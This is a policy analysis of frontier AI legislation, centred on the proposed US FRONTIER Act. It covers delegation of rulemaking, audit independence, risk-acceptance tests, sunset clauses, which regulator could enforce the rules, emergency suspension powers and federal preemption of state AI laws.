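Charlie Bullock of LawAI argues for rulemaking power in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), an essay on the draft bill that preceded the FRONTIER Act. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted" auditing standards, but the developer picks and pays its own auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete by giving their clients as little trouble as possible, and the Illinois statute does not explicitly let any official make rules to prevent this. In California, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that Bullock calls barebones, and the state has no realistic way to demand more.

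The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give rulemaking power to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and would then have to review them every year. The Under Secretary would also license the outside bodies that assess the largest developers and check that they are independent of the industry. If new technology made a body's methods obsolete, the Under Secretary would revoke its licence, so Congress would not have to predict which methods will fail.

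The bill also gives the Under Secretary a badly designed power to raise the compute and spending thresholds but never lower them. The Under Secretary could therefore release companies from the law but could not bring in a company that reaches the same danger with less compute or spending, even though the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling.

Rulemaking can also delay a duty, as it has with CIRCIA, the US cyber incident reporting law, whose detailed rule is still unfinished. A statute can avoid this by setting a start date that does not depend on the rules. American agencies also face a risk in court, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Bullock therefore wants Congress to state important powers expressly, such as the power to penalise a developer that ignores its auditor's findings.

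### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Critics object that delegation moves political choices to unelected people. Industry is well represented in CEN and CENELEC, and a decision about safety or fairness can look technical once it appears in their standards.

The most political question in frontier AI is what chance of mass death the public should accept in return for a useful product. Under the EU Code, each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and justifies them to the AI Office. The FRONTIER Act would instead put a test in the statute and have a licensed private body apply it. A model would need enough safeguards that its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is.

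A model with expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster has an expected loss of $10 billion, so on a simple reading it passes the test. Many voters would refuse that bet, particularly if the benefits went to the developer's customers and the losses to everybody else. Members of Congress can at least read the test and vote against it, which they could not do if it first appeared in a technical standard. But the private body would choose the estimates, and the same model would pass at 1% and fail at 10%. The bill would also protect that body from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless it committed wilful misconduct, so the main penalty for a careless estimate would be losing its licence.

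A legislature could set a numerical limit on the risk, but it would have to defend the number, and nobody can yet measure a model's risk well enough to apply one. American nuclear law did not set such a limit in the statute either. The regulator published its own numerical safety goals in 1986, after decades of experience with reactors. For AI, a statute could more realistically specify whose losses count and who makes the final decision, require that official to publish the reasons, and leave the choice of tests to engineers.

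### Detail that goes out of date, and expiry dates

A detailed statute can also fix in law one view of how an industry is organised. Meyers and colleagues argue that the AI Act assumes a chain in which one company makes a model, another builds it into a system, and a third uses the system. Companies now combine several models in one product, train models on each other's outputs, and distribute them through platforms that host thousands. Such platforms could be important for spotting and reporting risks, but the Act barely covers them. It also does not require the maker of an ordinary general-purpose model and the companies that build on it to tell each other about serious incidents.

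Meyers and colleagues would put general principles of cooperation in the law and let the AI Office issue guidance on what information companies should share. They accept that one company should carry the main responsibility before a product goes on sale, since this avoids duplicated work. Once it is on sale, they would require every company to share what the others need to fix a problem. They mostly criticize the Act itself, so their argument supports moving detail from the Act to rules that are easier to change, and is a weaker objection to detail in a code that experts can revise.

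An expiry date is another way to remove outdated detail, and it returns the decision to elected politicians. However, a useful law can lapse if they do nothing. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about attacks, expired after ten years on 30 September 2025, during a budget dispute. Congress revived it about six weeks later, but only for a short period. The AI Act guards against this by automatically renewing the Commission's five-year power to amend thresholds unless Parliament or the Council objects.

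It is safer to let the detail expire and keep the duty:

> (1) The regulator must make rules on how each kind of business carries out its duties under this Act.
>
> (2) Each rule lapses after three years unless the regulator reviews it and makes it again, with published reasons.
>
> (3) The duties in this Act apply whether or not a rule is in force.

If the regulator missed a deadline, developers would lack precise instructions but would still have to test their models, report dangers and guard their weights. The statute wouldn't name AI, although many of the rules made under it would.

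### Which regulator could apply a neutral duty

An official applying a general duty to a frontier developer needs to understand models, see them before release and be able to act before anyone is hurt.

| Regulator | Expertise | Access to unreleased models | Power to act before harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Consumer Product Safety Commission | Physical products and injuries | Doubtful, because the model is not yet a consumer product | Can seek recalls of hazardous consumer products |
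| US Federal Trade Commission | Deception, privacy and data security | Can demand documents in an investigation | Can seek orders against practices likely to injure consumers |
| US cyber agency, CISA | Attacks and software flaws | None by right | Mostly advice and warnings to companies |
| Under Secretary proposed in the FRONTIER Act | AI, but the office does not exist yet | Through assessment reports on the largest developers | Commerce Secretary could suspend a model |
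| EU AI Office | General-purpose AI models | Can demand access, but unclear for models that never reach the market | Can require safeguards or a recall |

A regulator's expertise depends partly on its funding. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's existing AI testing team, has an annual appropriation of $15 million. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have raised this to $100 million and let the centre pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). The FRONTIER Act itself would create a new office without appropriating any money for it. Regulators also compete for staff with the companies they supervise. Among the writers and advisers of *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, one Anthropic and one OpenAI.

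General law can sometimes give officials the power to act without the expertise. On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock takes no position on whether the decision was wise, but objects that officials had to improvise with powers not designed for frontier AI and that the company got no due process. The episode undermines the claim that existing law can never be used before harm occurs. It is also a reason not to rely on that law, since a developer could not have known beforehand what would trigger the ban or how to end it.

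The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, renewable only on fresh findings. The developer could ask for a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds. The Under Secretary's specialist office would still lack the power to subpoena documents after an incident, which the FTC, a general regulator, has.

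A legislature can combine the two approaches by keeping the duty general and assigning each industry to a regulator that understands it. The statute then mentions AI only in the clause that allocates enforcement. Australia plans a dedicated AI regulator, while New York gave its scheme to the Department of Financial Services. Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator can supervise Californian software companies as rigorously as the Commerce Department could. But the federal office has only been proposed in a bill, so for now the states may have no better choice than New York's.

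### Federal override of state AI laws

Congress can preempt, or override, state law on a subject. By 29 November 2026 it had passed no statute doing so for AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The administration had instead acted through Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. In July 2026 the FTC also asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

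None of these measures overrides a state law by itself. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to do that. Courts have not decided the question, because Colorado replaced its law in May before any judge ruled on the suits against it.

Most proposals for a federal statute would exempt "generally applicable" state laws from preemption, so a state's choice of words could decide whether its law survives. Bullock found in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (2025) that experts barely agree on what the phrase means. The narrowest version was in the moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate removed from a budget bill in 2025. As LawAI explained at the time, an amended text would have denied the exemption even to a general law if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A testing duty for all dangerous products might not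 qualify, since a frontier evaluation costs far more than a lorry maker's short memo.

Dean Ball's draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), would block new state duties on AI developers for three years in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mental health and disclosure. It exempts some general laws but defines the exemption in two ways. One passage exempts general laws only if they impose no duties on developers concerning the development, training, evaluation or release of models. Another exempts general laws that "do not target AI developers". A law requiring safety plans from every dangerous industry would meet the second condition but might fail the first.

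The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers for incident reporting, outside auditing and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the Act's targets. States could still enforce generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers.

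### Testing general words that reach only AI laboratories

A state might try to use that exception by removing the word "AI" from its law. The table compares five possible laws.

| State law | Ball's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers must publish a safety plan | Blocked for three years | Blocked |
| Anyone who uses over 10^26 operations to make one program or data file must publish a safety plan | Probably blocked | Probably blocked |
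| Every business whose product could kill more than 50 people must publish a safety plan | Uncertain, because the two passages conflict | Probably spared |
| An AI-specific rule that a regulator makes under the previous law | Probably blocked | Probably blocked |
| Frontier developers must protect their weights, with nothing to publish or report | Probably outside the four areas | Outside the three areas |

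The law with the operations threshold is a disguised AI law, and courts have ruled on similar laws. Federal law barred states from adding to its rules for slaughterhouses, but California banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the ban as it applied to federally inspected slaughterhouses, because it effectively controlled which pigs they could slaughter. Bullock relies on this case to predict that judges will look at what a state AI law does, regardless of its label.

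An article on Just Security, a law and policy site, compares the exception with American law on religious freedom, under which a neutral, generally applicable law can stand even if it burdens worship. In that field's leading case on disguised targeting, decided in 1993, the city of Hialeah, Florida, had banned the ritual killing of animals in terms that left out kosher slaughter, hunting and pest control, so the ban fell almost entirely on one Santeria church. The Supreme Court held that the ban was neither neutral nor generally applicable.

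A judge could also ask who the operations threshold would still cover if the AI laboratories left the state, and the answer is almost nobody. Committee reports and sponsors' speeches about chatbots would remove any remaining doubt that the laboratories were the target. A law covering every dangerous product does much better on this test, because chemical plants and makers of DNA synthesisers would still have to obey it. That breadth would protect its general clauses, though it also makes them expensive to enforce.

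The common compromise is therefore fragile in an American state. The FRONTIER Act would apply to regulations and orders as well as statutes, so a general reporting duty could survive while the rules that explain it to AI developers did not, leaving developers with only the vague wording. A state can limit the damage by putting any sentence that names AI in a separate section and declaring that the rest of the law stands if a court strikes that section out. Congress could also help by adopting a suggestion from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours general laws, and stating that updating a general law to cover violations committed with AI does not turn it into AI regulation.

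The last row of the table does not depend on neutral wording. The FRONTIER Act's three areas cover disclosure, audits and reports, so a state could pass a law that explicitly requires frontier developers to secure their weights or run their own tests. A developer might still argue that such a duty conflicts with the federal scheme, but the bill's list of areas would support the state's position. For these two of the three duties, the subject of the state law would matter more than whether it mentions AI.

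The bill may still change. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and it will die with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless it passes first. Democrats will then control the House. Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November, which Broadband Breakfast describes as "floor preemption", meaning that the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. A state would then have much less reason to avoid the word "AI", but it would have to show that its law is more protective. That is hard to judge if, for example, the state requires faster reports than the federal law but about fewer kinds of incident.
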